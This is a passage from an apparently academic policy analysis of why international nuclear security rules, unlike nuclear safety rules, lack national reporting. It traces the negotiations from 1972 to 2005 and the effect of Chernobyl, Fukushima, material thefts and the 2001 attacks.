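A gang looking for plutonium can choose its target, whereas nobody chooses which reactor has a worn bearing. If 19 sites have good locks and the twentieth has only a padlock on a shed, the gang will prefer the shed, and better locks at the other 19 will do little to stop it. Security therefore depends mostly on the least protected site, which makes it what economists call a weakest-link good. Barrett devotes a chapter of *Why cooperate?*, a book on global public goods, to those that "depend on the states that contribute the least".

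Sandler applies the idea to airports. If governments don't hold all airports to an agreed standard, terrorists test one after another until they find the weakest, and send their best team there. Bunn describes a nuclear system of hundreds of sites with no central control and little ability to find and repair the worst. In 2006 he counted potential bomb material in more than 40 countries, with protection that ranged from excellent to a night watchman and a chain-link fence. By 2018 he put the number of countries at more than 20, but a thief would still need only about 0.01% of the world's stock to cause a catastrophe.

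Improving security at some sites can also push attackers towards others, which Sandler models with two countries. Each gains 6 from strengthening its own defences, but each country's effort also takes 4 from both, partly because attacks move to the less protected one. Both strengthen their defences and end up with –2 each, worse off than if neither had. Here the countries do too much, whereas in the twenty-state example they did too little. For theft of plutonium, doing too little is probably the greater danger. A government that drives thieves to another country's storeroom hasn't made its own cities much safer, because a bomb made from the stolen plutonium could still be used against them. It gains more by driving away saboteurs, since much of the harm from sabotage stays near the site.

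The weakest-link argument supports a common minimum standard, almost universal membership and some means of finding the laggards. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2014) concluded that governments could no longer treat security as purely a national matter. A group of governance experts argued in a text published by South Korea's Asan Institute that the lack of transparency leaves weak links open to terrorists. But an accurate list of the weakest sites would also help thieves, so any review would have to keep its findings confidential, as the Safety Convention already does with its debates.

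Thieves also don't necessarily search the world for the weakest site. According to Bunn, the known thefts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium involved insiders, who steal from the place where they work. Weak sites are still more dangerous, because theft is easier there. But if insiders are the main threat, stronger protection at one site will push few thieves to another, so improving any site lowers the total risk, much as with reactor safety.

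### Rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is cost to industry. In Bunn and Harrell's survey, experts rated operators' worries about cost as the most important constraint on changes to national rules on nuclear security. Bunn describes repeated resistance from the American industry, which got an independent programme for testing security cancelled in the early 1980s, though a public outcry brought it back. But countries with old reactors also successfully resisted expensive safety upgrades, as the fate of the Swiss amendment showed, and writing a report every three years costs little. Cost helps to explain why the rules on protection are vague in both fields, but it does little to explain why only safety has regular reports.

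Differing views of the threat are a more promising explanation, since they are specific to security. Everyone accepts that equipment can fail, but the surveyed experts disagreed about whether a lone outsider posed a credible threat to a nuclear site. Many called the threat highly credible, while the Pakistani, Belgian and French experts and one of the Russians did not find it credible at all. Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "credible", which some took to mean that such a person might attack and others that he might succeed. But experts from countries with recent experience of serious terrorism generally found a wider range of threats credible, while those from Hungary and Kazakhstan found almost none credible.

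The survey suggests that views of the threat were not decisive, because some of the most worried governments were the least open to review. India, Pakistan and the United States all took terrorism very seriously, but they were the notable countries that had hosted no foreign or IAEA review. The United States received its first IAEA mission in October 2013, after the survey. A government that fears attack has more reason to want strong rules for others, and perhaps also more reason to keep its own defences secret.

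All three also have nuclear weapons, which introduces another rival explanation. Podvig estimated that states with nuclear weapons held about 98% of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 47* (2016) put the military share at 83%, none of it covered by international security standards. The guards, procedures and habits of secrecy that protect civilian plutonium often developed alongside those that protect warheads.

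The break-up of the Soviet Union suggests that weapons secrets mattered more than sovereignty in general. Bunn recounts that the new states outside Russia had little interest in protecting Soviet nuclear secrets and readily accepted American help. By 1996–1998 virtually all their sites with weapons-usable material had modern security systems. Negotiations with Russia, which kept the weapons, went much more slowly. The other states were newly independent and might have been expected to guard their sovereignty closely. They needed the money, but so did Russia. Closeness to weapons can't be the whole answer, though, because both treaties exclude military sites and most countries with nuclear power stations have no weapons programme to hide.

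The IAEA's founding mandate, which covers safety standards but not security work, is a weaker explanation, because the reporting system for safety doesn't rest on the agency's powers. Hibbs notes that governments gave the IAEA no authority under the Safety Convention to make rules or verify anything. They could have copied this arrangement for security without amending the agency's Statute. Still, the agency's leaders have been careful about going beyond what members ask. *Beyond Nuclear Summitry* (Findlay 2014) reports that Director General Yukiya Amano, asked in 2013 whether the IAEA might take over functions from world leaders' nuclear security summits, replied that this was up to the participating states. The mandate may have mattered indirectly, because decades of work on safety standards gave reviewers detailed criteria to apply. In 2018, Bunn judged the IAEA's security guidance to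 be newer and less detailed.

The last rival explanation is the lack of an industry body with a shared stake in security. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, and every power reactor in the world now belongs to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members agree to peer reviews of one another's safety. The World Institute for Nuclear Security spreads good security practice on a smaller scale, but Bunn found no industry peer reviews of security. Companies already used to safety inspections by their competitors probably had less to fear from a government report on safety.

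It is less clear why operators formed such a body for safety but not for security. Bunn expects that an act of nuclear terrorism would ruin the industry's prospects for large-scale growth, so operators in principle share an interest in preventing one. But American operators organised only after Three Mile Island showed them that an accident at one company's plant could harm all the others. No theft or sabotage has had the same effect, which may be why they have no equivalent body for security.

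## What governments rejected when security rules were negotiated, 1972–2005

Governments twice negotiated binding rules for guarding nuclear material inside their own borders, first from 1977 to 1979 and then from 1999 to 2005. Both times the United States proposed more than the others would accept. The proposals they rejected, and the reasons they gave, help show which explanations for why security stayed weaker than safety the evidence supports.

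### The 1970s talks

In 1972 negotiators finished the rules for IAEA safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those rules were meant to address diversion of material by governments and did not cover theft, so in the same year the agency began to draft recommendations on physical protection. It issued a revised version in 1975 as INFCIRC/225. The American arms-control lawyer Jenkins (1998), in *Establishing International Standards for Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, points out that the recommendations covered material in use, storage and transport, at home and abroad, for both peaceful and military purposes. Governments could accept this wide scope because the recommendations were not binding.

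The treaty that followed was much narrower. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it grew out of an American initiative of 1974. The 1975 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference endorsed the idea. Negotiations began in 1977 and ended with a session in Vienna from 17 to 26 October 1979. The European Commission's *Participation Euratom in the International Convention* (1979) reports 58 participating countries besides Euratom.

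The original American draft covered civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport as well as in international transport. George Bunn, who helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the United States, and Steinhausler report in *Guarding Nuclear Reactors and Material From Terrorists and Thieves* that "important potential parties" objected to the domestic requirements, and the final treaty protected material only in international transport. Jenkins adds that the negotiators considered transport the most urgent problem and left domestic standards for later. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, attributes the narrow scope to the states' position that physical protection was a domestic matter.

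The United States wanted rules for other countries' civilian stores but objected to wording that would have extended the standards to military material, including the stocks for its own weapons. Both disputes ended in compromise wording in the preamble.

Concerns about sovereignty, or perhaps cost, fit governments' refusal to cover domestic material better than secrecy does, since almost all nuclear material spends most of its time in one country. Secrecy explains little of the refusal because a government can be required to put guards and a fence around a storeroom without having to tell anyone where the guards stand.

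Governments also neglected the one regular disclosure they had agreed to make, which was to submit their laws and regulations. In 1998 Jenkins wrote that most parties had not done so, although laws are rarely secret. The first review conference, in 1992, had modest aims. The parties asked the IAEA to re-examine INFCIRC/225, mainly to make sure its categories of material matched those in the treaty.

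### The American draft of 1998

The break-up of the Soviet Union gave the United States a new reason to try again. *Raising International Standards for Protecting Nuclear Materials from Theft and Sabotage* (George Bunn, 2000) cites an American estimate that Russia and the other former Soviet republics held about 650 tonnes of weapons-usable material, not counting the material in Russian weapons. The US Department of Energy had so far declared only 50 tonnes of the material in Russia adequately protected.

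In 1998 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to other foreign ministers to recommend a stronger convention, and her government sent them a draft. The draft would have extended the convention's standards to civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport. Each party would have had to provide protection at least "comparable to the recommendations" in the current version of INFCIRC/225. Later IAEA revisions would have bound a party only after it accepted them.

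Every party would also have reported to the IAEA on its physical protection measures at least every five years, and the parties would have met every five years to discuss the reports. The system resembled the Safety Convention's, but with longer intervals.

The United States left measures that might have caused alarm out of its proposal. It asked for no IAEA inspections or visits by foreign reviewers, and it kept the exemption for military material. A government would still have had to submit a report, but if the IAEA or another party requested specific information about it, the government could have refused on the ground that its own law protected nuclear secrets.

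The proposed standard was not especially strict either. The fourth revision of INFCIRC/225, which the IAEA issued in 1999, let governments base their protection on their own evaluation of the threat. The previous version had encouraged armed guards, but the new one accepted unarmed guards if armed forces could arrive in time to stop an attack. American rules for stored nuclear weapons were much stricter. They required two layers of fencing, armed guards, and electronic monitoring, and they prohibited anyone from entering the vault alone.

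Some countries would still have had to spend money. The fourth revision recommended vehicle barriers to protect reactors and storage sites from truck bombs. At two conferences in 1997, experts described practices in 19 countries, but only those from the Czech Republic, Germany, Japan and the United States said their countries required such barriers for weapons-usable material.

About 40 countries sent experts to meetings in Vienna between late 1999 and early 2000 to decide whether the convention needed revision. The European Commission (2006) later recalled that some countries thought it did, mainly because it did not adequately cover domestic material or attacks on facilities. IAEA staff pointed to smuggling of weapons-usable material, the privatisation of nuclear power companies, and the growth in civilian stocks that would result from dismantling warheads.

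In a note dated 22 October 1999, Belgium, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom disagreed, calling it "inopportune" to consider the case for revision at that point. All five held significant amounts of civilian plutonium, so binding standards would have applied to them directly. They first wanted studies of how likely illicit trafficking was and of what the IAEA and some advanced nuclear countries had already achieved through training and assistance. The other experts preferred this plan to the American one and appointed a smaller working group, which they hoped would report by May 2001.

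The five governments questioned whether the problem was serious enough to need a stronger treaty. George Bunn's summary of the note contains no complaint that reports would expose secrets. All of the governments except Sweden had already agreed with other holders of plutonium to consider the recommendations in INFCIRC/225 in their own practices, as appropriate. They seem to have objected more to a legal duty to follow the recommendations than to their content.

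The United States then gave up much of its draft. In a statement issued after the November 1999 meeting, it still wanted the convention to cover domestic material, but it would ask parties only to give "due consideration" to INFCIRC/225. It also dropped the periodic reports and proposed that parties find some other way to show they were observing the convention.

Negotiators at the United Nations in New York had recently weakened a draft treaty on nuclear terrorism in a similar way. Russia's first draft would have required parties to adopt laws and regulations to "ensure physical protection" of nuclear material and installations. By October 1998 a working group had replaced this with a promise to "make every effort" to adopt appropriate measures, taking the IAEA's recommendations into account. Since Russia had proposed the stronger wording, the resistance was probably not just a reaction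 to American leadership.

Some governments had nevertheless accepted INFCIRC/225 as a minimum in agreements among smaller groups. Jenkins gives two examples: the treaty that made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and an agreement under which Russia disposed of uranium from its warheads by selling it to the United States. Sovereignty therefore did not stop governments from binding themselves to the recommendations when they had a particular partner or regional aim, but accepting the same duty towards every party to a global treaty may have been harder.

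### The five exclusions of May 2001

The working group had little information about how governments protected nuclear material at home. No treaty required governments to disclose such information, and most regarded it as confidential. This made it harder to establish how badly the world needed stronger rules.

According to Bunn and Steinhausler, the experts relied partly on the observation that all the smuggled material known to the IAEA seemed to have come from domestic use, storage or transport, which the convention did not cover. The experts also noted that the amount of peaceful nuclear material under safeguards had grown sixfold since the late 1970s. Those from developing countries reported trouble persuading their legislatures to pass laws or fund physical protection, because no treaty required it. They wanted an international obligation to help them make the case at home, contrary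 to what the sovereignty argument predicts.

In May 2001 the full expert meeting concluded that international rules on physical protection clearly needed strengthening, and it recommended a "well defined amendment". The IAEA's *Measures to Improve the Security of Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Materials* (2001), document GC(45)/INF/14, sets out what the experts wanted it to contain. It should extend the convention to domestic material and to sabotage, stress national responsibility and the protection of confidential information, and include a set of objectives and principles. It should "clearly exclude" five other subjects:

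- a requirement to report to the international community on physical protection
- a peer review mechanism
- mandatory application of INFCIRC/225, even through a duty to give it "due consideration"
- mandatory international oversight of physical protection
- nuclear material and facilities for military use

So the experts ruled out even the weaker wording the United States had offered eighteen months earlier. They also excluded compulsory oversight and military material, neither of which had been in the 1998 draft. Bunn and Steinhausler add that the experts opposed any procedure for raising standards later without another full amendment. American experts supported some form of verification but could not overcome the opposition.

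Only the list of twelve Fundamental Principles survived from INFCIRC/225. The working group had asked the IAEA's staff to extract "Fundamentals and Requirements" from the recommendations. The resulting paper contained objectives and principles but no specific measures such as vehicle barriers. A government could accept the principles without taking on the more exact and possibly more expensive advice they came from.

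### From September 2001 to July 2005

The IAEA's Board of Governors discussed the experts' report on 11 September 2001, the day of the attacks in the United States. It endorsed the principles and welcomed the plan to draft an amendment. Several members supported revising the convention, while others wanted to study related issues first. One member, whom the chairman did not name, stressed what the amendment should cover and exclude.

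Ten days later the agency's General Conference adopted a resolution with the same title as the Board's document, the IAEA's *Measures to Improve the Security of Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Materials* (2001). The delegates asked the agency to review all its programmes to help prevent nuclear terrorism. But they also welcomed the drafting of a well-defined amendment "as referred to in paragraph 5" of the earlier paper, and paragraph 5 contains the five exclusions. Governments' first response to the attacks therefore kept the limits that the experts had set in May.

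In October 2001 George Bunn and Steinhausler still thought the attacks might lead to a new effort to add verification or reporting. The official record of the negotiations, the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006), contains no sign that such an effort succeeded. A drafting group met six times between December 2001 and March 2003, with about 50 states represented each time. Denis Flory, from a French institute for radiological protection and nuclear safety, chaired the group.

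France said the group agreed on over 90% of the text. The main dispute was over a clause that exempted some activities of armed forces from the convention. Mexico objected that the clause might let a soldier who sabotaged a nuclear plant in peacetime escape extradition. The drafters also split almost evenly over whether environmental damage should be a criminal offence.

Austria and 24 other states, including the United States and three of the five states that wrote the 1999 note, proposed a compromise in July 2004. China added a clause making clear that the convention did not authorise force against peaceful nuclear sites. By February 2005 a majority of the parties had asked for a conference, which opened in Vienna on 4 July.

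Governments made further written proposals. Canada wanted to stop countries from refusing extradition on the ground that an offence was political, Japan wanted wider rules on accomplices, and Norway and twelve others wanted to restore the reference to the environment. Mexico and Argentina proposed changes to the clause on armed forces, and Paraguay wanted the convention to cover other radioactive material as well. None of these proposals would have introduced reports, peer review, international oversight or a duty to follow INFCIRC/225. Argentina wanted weaker rules, arguing that a principle was not a legal norm, so parties should only "have regard" to the Fundamental Principles instead of applying them.

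On the first afternoon, delegates sent several articles to the drafting committee without comment, including those on national responsibility, sovereign rights, the exemption for military material and the protection of confidential information. The conference's president, Alec Baer of Switzerland, had already warned that if delegates opened the agreed "package", it might be impossible to wrap up again.

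According to Japan's delegation, Baer had also presided over the conference that adopted the Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste, which requires regular national reports. The delegates are therefore unlikely to have left out reporting because they overlooked that model.

On 7 July bombers attacked London's transport system. On 8 July the conference adopted the Amendment by consensus, with all five exclusions still in place. Baer told the delegates that the bombings were a strong argument for ratifying the Amendment quickly.

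| | US draft, 1998 | US position, late 1999 | Expert meeting, May 2001 | Amendment, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian material at home | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| INFCIRC/225 | Comparable protection required | "Due consideration" | Excluded, even as "due consideration" | Preamble says such recommendations can give guidance |
| National reports | At least every five years | Another way to show compliance | Excluded | Laws and regulations only |
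| Foreign inspections or review visits | Not sought | Not sought | Oversight and peer review excluded | None |

The 2001 attacks made governments more willing to adopt rules on domestic material and sabotage, which the experts had already recommended in May 2001, before the attacks. France told the 2005 conference that in 1999 not everyone had been convinced an amendment was needed, and that the terrorist threat had changed this. But governments did not become more willing to accept the scrutiny that the experts had ruled out.

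### The reasons governments gave

France gave the fullest official explanation of the exclusions in its statement to the 2005 conference. It had signed the 1999 note, and a French expert had led the drafting, so it had good reason to know how the limits came about. It gave three reasons: physical protection was primarily the responsibility of states, the measures states took against threats were "highly sensitive and confidential", and some countries, including France, had military nuclear activities. France also said that provisions governments could envisage in the safety conventions were not possible for security.

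Of these reasons, only the first, state responsibility, could account for all five exclusions. Confidentiality is a plausible objection to peer review but a weaker one to reports, which can leave out sensitive details. It hardly applies to a binding version of INFCIRC/225, because the recommendations are public and a promise to follow them would tell a thief very little about any particular site. Military activities explain why France wanted an exemption for military material, but the United States had never proposed removing that exemption.

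Pakistan's first condition for accepting the Amendment was that responsibility for physical protection rested entirely with the state concerned. It also expected stronger protection to promote cooperation in peaceful nuclear energy "without undue restrictions", which suggests it worried that wealthier countries might use security standards as grounds for refusing to export nuclear technology. Japan called strict control of confidential information a prerequisite for physical protection, but it also urged countries to share their experience.

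In September 2014, a committee of the IAEA's General Conference was drafting a resolution on nuclear security that would have encouraged regular meetings where countries could share lessons from the agency's advisory missions on physical protection. Russia's representative objected, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Meeting* (2015). He said that exchanging information was simple in safety but that confidentiality complicated it in security, and he did not want member states to encourage what seemed to be a "new, light mechanism" for doing so.

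But he also said that Russia would not object if the agency's staff organised such meetings themselves and some states chose to attend. Because the same people could have exchanged the same information at either kind of meeting, Russia was resisting a commitment by governments more than the disclosure of any particular secret. The United States replied that member states had requested the first such meeting the year before, and France saw no reason for them not to encourage more.

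Other Russian objections that afternoon had more to do with sovereignty. The representative opposed a paragraph on setting up a competent authority for nuclear security. He said the subject was directly linked to national security and countries could not be expected to have one authority for all of it. He also wanted the text to refer to each country's "national" nuclear industry, so that it could not be read as allowing governments to deal with companies in other states.

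The committee also argued again about military material. Switzerland, speaking for twelve countries, proposed a line in the preamble recognising that states were responsible for securing it. It stressed that the line would create no new obligation for the IAEA and have no direct operational consequences. India and Russia preferred compromise wording from the year before, which referred to all nuclear material without mentioning military purposes. Pakistan objected that the new line would expand the agency's mandate. All three countries have nuclear weapons, but so does the United States, which had opposed including military material in the 1970s and now favoured mentioning it. Governments with nuclear weapons therefore did not always refuse to discuss the subject.

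### Secrecy, sovereignty and other motives

The negotiating record suggests that secrecy doesn't fully explain the missing reports. The 1998 draft would have let governments protect their secrets by refusing to answer specific questions, but they still rejected the duty to report. They also rejected a duty to follow published recommendations.

A defender of the secrecy explanation could answer that a legal right to stay silent has limited practical use. If a government refused to say whether it tested its guards, others might infer that it did not, and its allies might press it privately. Officials may also have feared that a short report would grow longer at each conference. These concerns are reasonable, but they are partly about being judged by foreigners, which is a matter of sovereignty.

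Some governments were also fairly open when they could choose what to disclose. George Bunn found that several had provided a great deal of information at the 1997 conferences. But seven of the 19 countries gave no information on the threats they perceived, and information on inspections or tests was missing for seven. Bunn proposed a standard questionnaire that countries could answer voluntarily each year. The record from 1997 to 2014 is more consistent with governments wanting to choose when and how much to disclose than with their believing that all such information was too dangerous to share.

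Bunn and Steinhausler tentatively suggest three other motives. Nuclear companies in important developed countries may have resisted the cost. Some European governments may not have believed that material stolen in the Congo or Colombia could threaten them. China and Russia may have feared inspections or having to report to other countries. All three are conjecture, and the evidence for them is uneven.

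Cost could explain why governments would not make INFCIRC/225 binding, since few of the countries in the 1997 comparison reported requiring vehicle barriers. It explains much less about reports, which are inexpensive to write. The European note of 1999 gives some support to the idea that governments were indifferent, because it expressed enough doubt about the likelihood of trafficking to request a study. But Belgium had little reason to think the problem remote, since in 1998 police in Italy and Belgium had recovered highly enriched uranium stolen from a research reactor in the Congo.

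The best evidence for Russia is its position in 2014, thirteen years after the expert meeting, when relations with the West were much worse. Russia disliked new commitments to exchange information then, but this can't establish what its experts feared in 2001. China's main contribution to the negotiations was about the use of force against nuclear sites, which is unrelated to reporting.

Official statements are also an imperfect guide to motives, because governments tend to present their past conduct favourably. In 2005 the United Kingdom told the conference that European Union members "had long spearheaded" the effort to strengthen the convention, but in 1999 it and four other members had tried to postpone the question. Delegates could respectably cite sovereignty and confidentiality in public, but few would admit that their governments did not want to pay for security measures such as fences.

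The published documents do not show which experts demanded each exclusion in 2001, or how many did. The convention allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt an amendment, but the drafters aimed for consensus, which gave reluctant governments more influence than they would have had in a vote. A small group may have been enough to keep reporting out. The others may have opposed it too, or thought an amendment without it was better than none.

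American negotiators also had little example to offer others. George Bunn urged the United States to accept the fourth revision of INFCIRC/225 as a minimum for its own weapons-usable material and to invite foreign reviewers to its civilian sites. He recalled that in 1967, when allies objected to safeguards under the proposed Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States had volunteered one of its own nuclear power plants for IAEA inspection. Bunn, who had taken part in those negotiations, believed the offer helped win the allies over. The United States received no IAEA physical protection mission until well after the 2005 conference.

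Governments were slow to accept even the duties that survived negotiation. In Arms Control Today's *Enforcing International Standards*, George Bunn noted that only five of the convention's 112 parties had ratified the Amendment by September 2006. Low urgency probably explains more of that delay than secrecy does, since the Amendment required no reports on how well a country guarded its material. The same lack of urgency may also have made it easier to give up the reporting duty during the negotiations.

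## How accidents, thefts and attacks changed the rules

If governments kept security rules weak because the matter didn't seem urgent, a big enough shock should have changed their minds. The table lists the main events from 1979 to 2014 that might have done so. The last column shows the time between each event and the adoption of a rule, though the event did not necessarily cause the rule.

| Event | Harm in other countries | Binding international rules that followed | Time to adoption |
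|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | None | None | – |
| Chernobyl accident, 1986 | Fallout across Europe | Conventions on notification and assistance; Safety Convention | 5 months; 8 years |
| Fukushima accident, 2011 | Very little | No global rule | – |
| Thefts of weapons-usable material, from 1992 | None known | 2005 Amendment | 13 years |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Many foreign victims, but no nuclear harm | Resolution 1540; 2005 Amendment | 2½ years; 4 years |
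| Breaches at Pelindaba, Y-12 and Doel, 2007–2014 | None | None | – |

### Three reactor accidents

Before 1986 governments had few binding rules on reactor safety, although they had long had such rules for ships and aircraft. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) attributes the difference to power plants staying in one country. In the 1960s IAEA members worked on an agreement to help one another in nuclear emergencies but abandoned it as unattainable.

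Interest revived in 1979, when part of the fuel melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped and no other country suffered harm. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a convention on safety cooperation and emergency assistance, but governments expected a treaty to take a long time, so they started with voluntary guidelines, which the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985.

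On 26 April 1986 an explosion and fire destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The accident killed 31 people in the immediate aftermath and spread radiation across Europe. The Soviet government admitted it only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Governments then took four months to negotiate the kind of treaty they had put off after Three Mile Island. They adopted two conventions that September. One requires a state to notify others of an accident that has affected or might affect them, and the other requires states to cooperate in arranging help.

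These two accidents are a fairly good test of the spillover explanation, because governments considered much the same proposal after each one and accepted it only after fallout had crossed borders. But the second time, the drafters could also start from existing guidelines, and both superpowers wanted a result. US President Ronald Reagan called for a collective international focus on nuclear safety, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international regime. Gorbachev's support probably mattered a good deal, since the new duty to warn would have applied to his own government's conduct that spring.

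Neither convention obliges a government to tell others how safe its reactors are. The Safety Convention introduced that duty in 1994, but it is harder to say how much Chernobyl contributed to it. An IAEA conference called for a common approach to safety only in September 1991, more than five years after the accident, and the delegates still said that safety should be "primarily enforced at national levels".

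By then the Soviet bloc was falling apart. *New Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019) notes that the fall of communism exposed the risks of the region's ageing reactors. Papers sent to the U.S. Congress in 1995 presented the treaty as an important complement to aid programmes for countries that still ran older Soviet designs. These included the surviving reactors at Chernobyl, which were still producing electricity. In 1994 the Los Angeles Times, in *Ukraine Feels Global Pressure to Close Chernobyl Plant*, reported that the draft convention might oblige Ukraine to shut the plant. Western governments were therefore worried about particular reactors, and had recently seen how much damage such a reactor could do.

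The duty to report caused surprisingly little trouble. At their first meeting, in May 1992, 90 experts from 45 countries agreed that parties would report on how they carried out the treaty and meet to review the reports, according to Jankowitsch and Flakus in *International convention on nuclear safety*. The experts later said they wanted a convention with an "incentive character". In 1993 the US Congress's audit office found, in *Nuclear Safety*, that most countries' representatives favoured general principles and opposed enforcement by the IAEA or any other international body.

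Safety negotiators probably accepted reporting because it was milder than enforcement. In 2001, the experts on the security treaty also wanted general principles without enforcement, but they ruled out reporting too. Chernobyl may help explain why the safety negotiators started from a more ambitious position, but it can't be the only reason, since the security experts could have copied the finished Safety Convention.

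A nuclear disaster does not always lead to a stronger treaty. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011, in a rich country with an experienced regulator, but the attempt to tighten the Safety Convention ended in 2015 with the non-binding Vienna Declaration. The European Union made stricter rules for its own members, but the global treaty's text did not change.

One reason may be that Fukushima did much less harm abroad than Chernobyl, since the wind carried most of the fallout out over the Pacific. This fits the spillover explanation, but cost fits equally well. The proposed amendment would have forced expensive work on old reactors, whereas the 1986 conventions mainly called for governments to report accidents and offer help. Governments may also have felt less need for a new rule because they already had a treaty under which they could question Japan. We can't choose between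 these explanations from this case alone, but it shows that a severe and very visible accident is not enough by itself to produce a new rule.

### Stolen uranium and plutonium

The Soviet collapse exposed badly guarded nuclear material and, at about the same time, unsafe reactors. In *Beyond Crises*, Matthew Bunn (2012) counts about 20 well-documented cases of theft and smuggling of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, including a theft of 1.5 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium in 1992 and two thefts from Russian naval facilities in 1993.

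Most of the seizures were small. States confirmed 18 incidents to the IAEA for 1993 to 2007, three of them accidental losses. Five of the other 15 involved less than a gram, although smugglers often claim that such amounts are samples of a larger stock. In 2011, police in Moldova arrested six people who reportedly had 4.4 grams of weapon-grade uranium and said they could supply nine kilograms for $31 million.

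As far as anyone knows, the stolen material harmed nobody abroad. The thefts helped persuade the United States to propose its stronger treaty in 1998, but they did not convince the five European governments that wanted the risk studied first.

In the 1990s, many of the same governments were dealing with both nuclear safety and nuclear security in the collapsing Soviet state. European Sources Online reported before the Moscow nuclear summit of April 1996 that leaders were expected to endorse both the Safety Convention and a clamp-down on nuclear trafficking there. The decade's politics were unusually good for cooperation with Russia on both problems, so they can't explain why only safety got a treaty with regular reports. The obvious difference is that a Soviet reactor accident had contaminated much of Europe, while the badly guarded storerooms had only frightened people. The storerooms were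 also closer to weapons secrets, and the United States could pay for locks and fences without waiting for a treaty.

Thefts are also easier to overlook than fallout, which any neighbouring country with a radiation monitor can detect. After 2008 the IAEA stopped publicly updating its list of incidents involving plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Bunn says the US government regards a significant number of other cases as confirmed, but only at the classified level. A government that wanted to build public pressure for stricter rules would not have been free to publish some of its evidence.

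### The attacks of 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 in the United States killed nearly 3,000 people, including citizens of many other countries. No nuclear site was hit, but the attacks changed nuclear law because they made it much harder to argue that no terrorist group could organise a large operation or would want to kill so many people.

The quickest binding result was Security Council Resolution 1540, in April 2004, which also came closer than any treaty to making governments answer questions about security. George Bunn wrote in Arms Control Today that, by December 2006, 133 states had reported to the committee that collects the reports and 58 had not. The committee reminded the states that had not reported and sent questions to those whose reports it found incomplete, but it had never asked the Council to issue an order to any of them.

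The Security Council demanded these reports even though governments had kept reporting out of the planned treaty amendment. The Council's 15 members can bind all other states, so it did not need each government's consent, as a treaty does. Some analysts questioned whether it had the legal authority to demand the reports. Council members also disagreed about how long the work would take, and they initially set up the committee for only two years, later extending its term. The reports covered many subjects besides the guarding of nuclear sites, and a state could satisfy the committee without showing that its guards were effective.

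The 2005 Amendment took longer. Governments adopted it almost four years after the attacks, and it came into force in 2016, nearly fifteen years after them. The first of the 1986 conventions took effect one month after its adoption, but the comparison is unfair because that convention needed only three states to bring it into force. The Safety Convention needed 22, including 17 with a working reactor. The Amendment needed two-thirds of all parties to the Physical Protection Convention. With 112 parties in 2006, that meant 75 ratifications, and the number rose as more countries joined.

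Early on, governments were about equally slow to ratify both treaties. Three had ratified the Safety Convention seven months after it opened for signature, and five had ratified the Amendment fourteen months after its adoption. The Amendment therefore took eleven years to enter into force, until 2016, partly because the rule for entry into force was demanding and not only because governments were reluctant.

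Resolution 1540 applied from the start, but it did not quickly fix security at the worst sites. Matthew Bunn describes a foreign site that American experts visited between 2005 and 2010. It held enough highly enriched uranium to fall into Category I but had no perimeter fence, intrusion sensors or video surveillance.

### Breaches at nuclear sites

In November 2007 two armed groups attacked Pelindaba, a South African site that stores hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. One group got inside and shot a worker in the emergency control centre. According to Bunn, the attackers left without the site's security forces engaging them. They took no uranium, and no other country suffered harm.

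In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, reached the outer wall of a store of highly enriched uranium at Y-12, an American weapons site in Tennessee. The government then dismissed the company that supplied the guards. In August 2014 someone deliberately wrecked the turbine of a reactor at Doel in Belgium. The damage was outside the nuclear part of the plant and released no radiation, but it kept the reactor out of service for more than four months. The operator afterwards tightened its control over staff.

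None of these breaches led to a new binding international rule. The Physical Protection Convention would not have covered Y-12 anyway, because it excludes military material. Pelindaba and Doel were the kind of event the 2005 Amendment was meant to prevent, but both happened while it still lacked the ratifications needed to take effect.

Security incidents have changed rules within countries, sometimes quickly. Bunn describes American nuclear security as long periods of complacency interrupted by incidents. In 1972 gunmen took Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics, and the following year the United States imposed new security requirements on nuclear material. In 1983 a truck bomb destroyed a US Marine barracks in Lebanon. Concern about such bombs, congressional investigations and failed security tests led to a review of all Department of Energy sites. The reviewers made 94 recommendations,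 and the department spent an estimated $1.5 billion on them over the next few years. The 2001 attacks led the United States to tighten security again.

Neither Munich nor the Lebanon bombing involved nuclear energy, so governments can evidently learn from a security event that did no nuclear damage. Bunn adds that tests and official investigations sometimes led to reforms without an attack. He also warns that countries react differently, and that officials in some respond to an incident by explaining why it could never happen again.

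The American record suggests that the absence of a nuclear security disaster matters less for national rules than for international ones. A government that sees an attack abroad can immediately hire more guards for its own sites without asking anyone. But after Chernobyl, the Swedish and Austrian governments could do little about the foreign reactors they feared except press the owners for information and improvements. Stolen plutonium ought to create the same pressure, since it may also come from a foreign site, but Bunn thinks many officials regard nuclear terrorism as mainly an American problem.

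### Attacks by states

The 2005 Amendment covers theft and terrorism but leaves attacks by armed forces in a war to the law of war. An ordinary guard force could not stop an army or an air force. Wars at nuclear sites therefore test the law of war rather than the Amendment, but they also show how governments respond when people deliberately endanger a nuclear plant.

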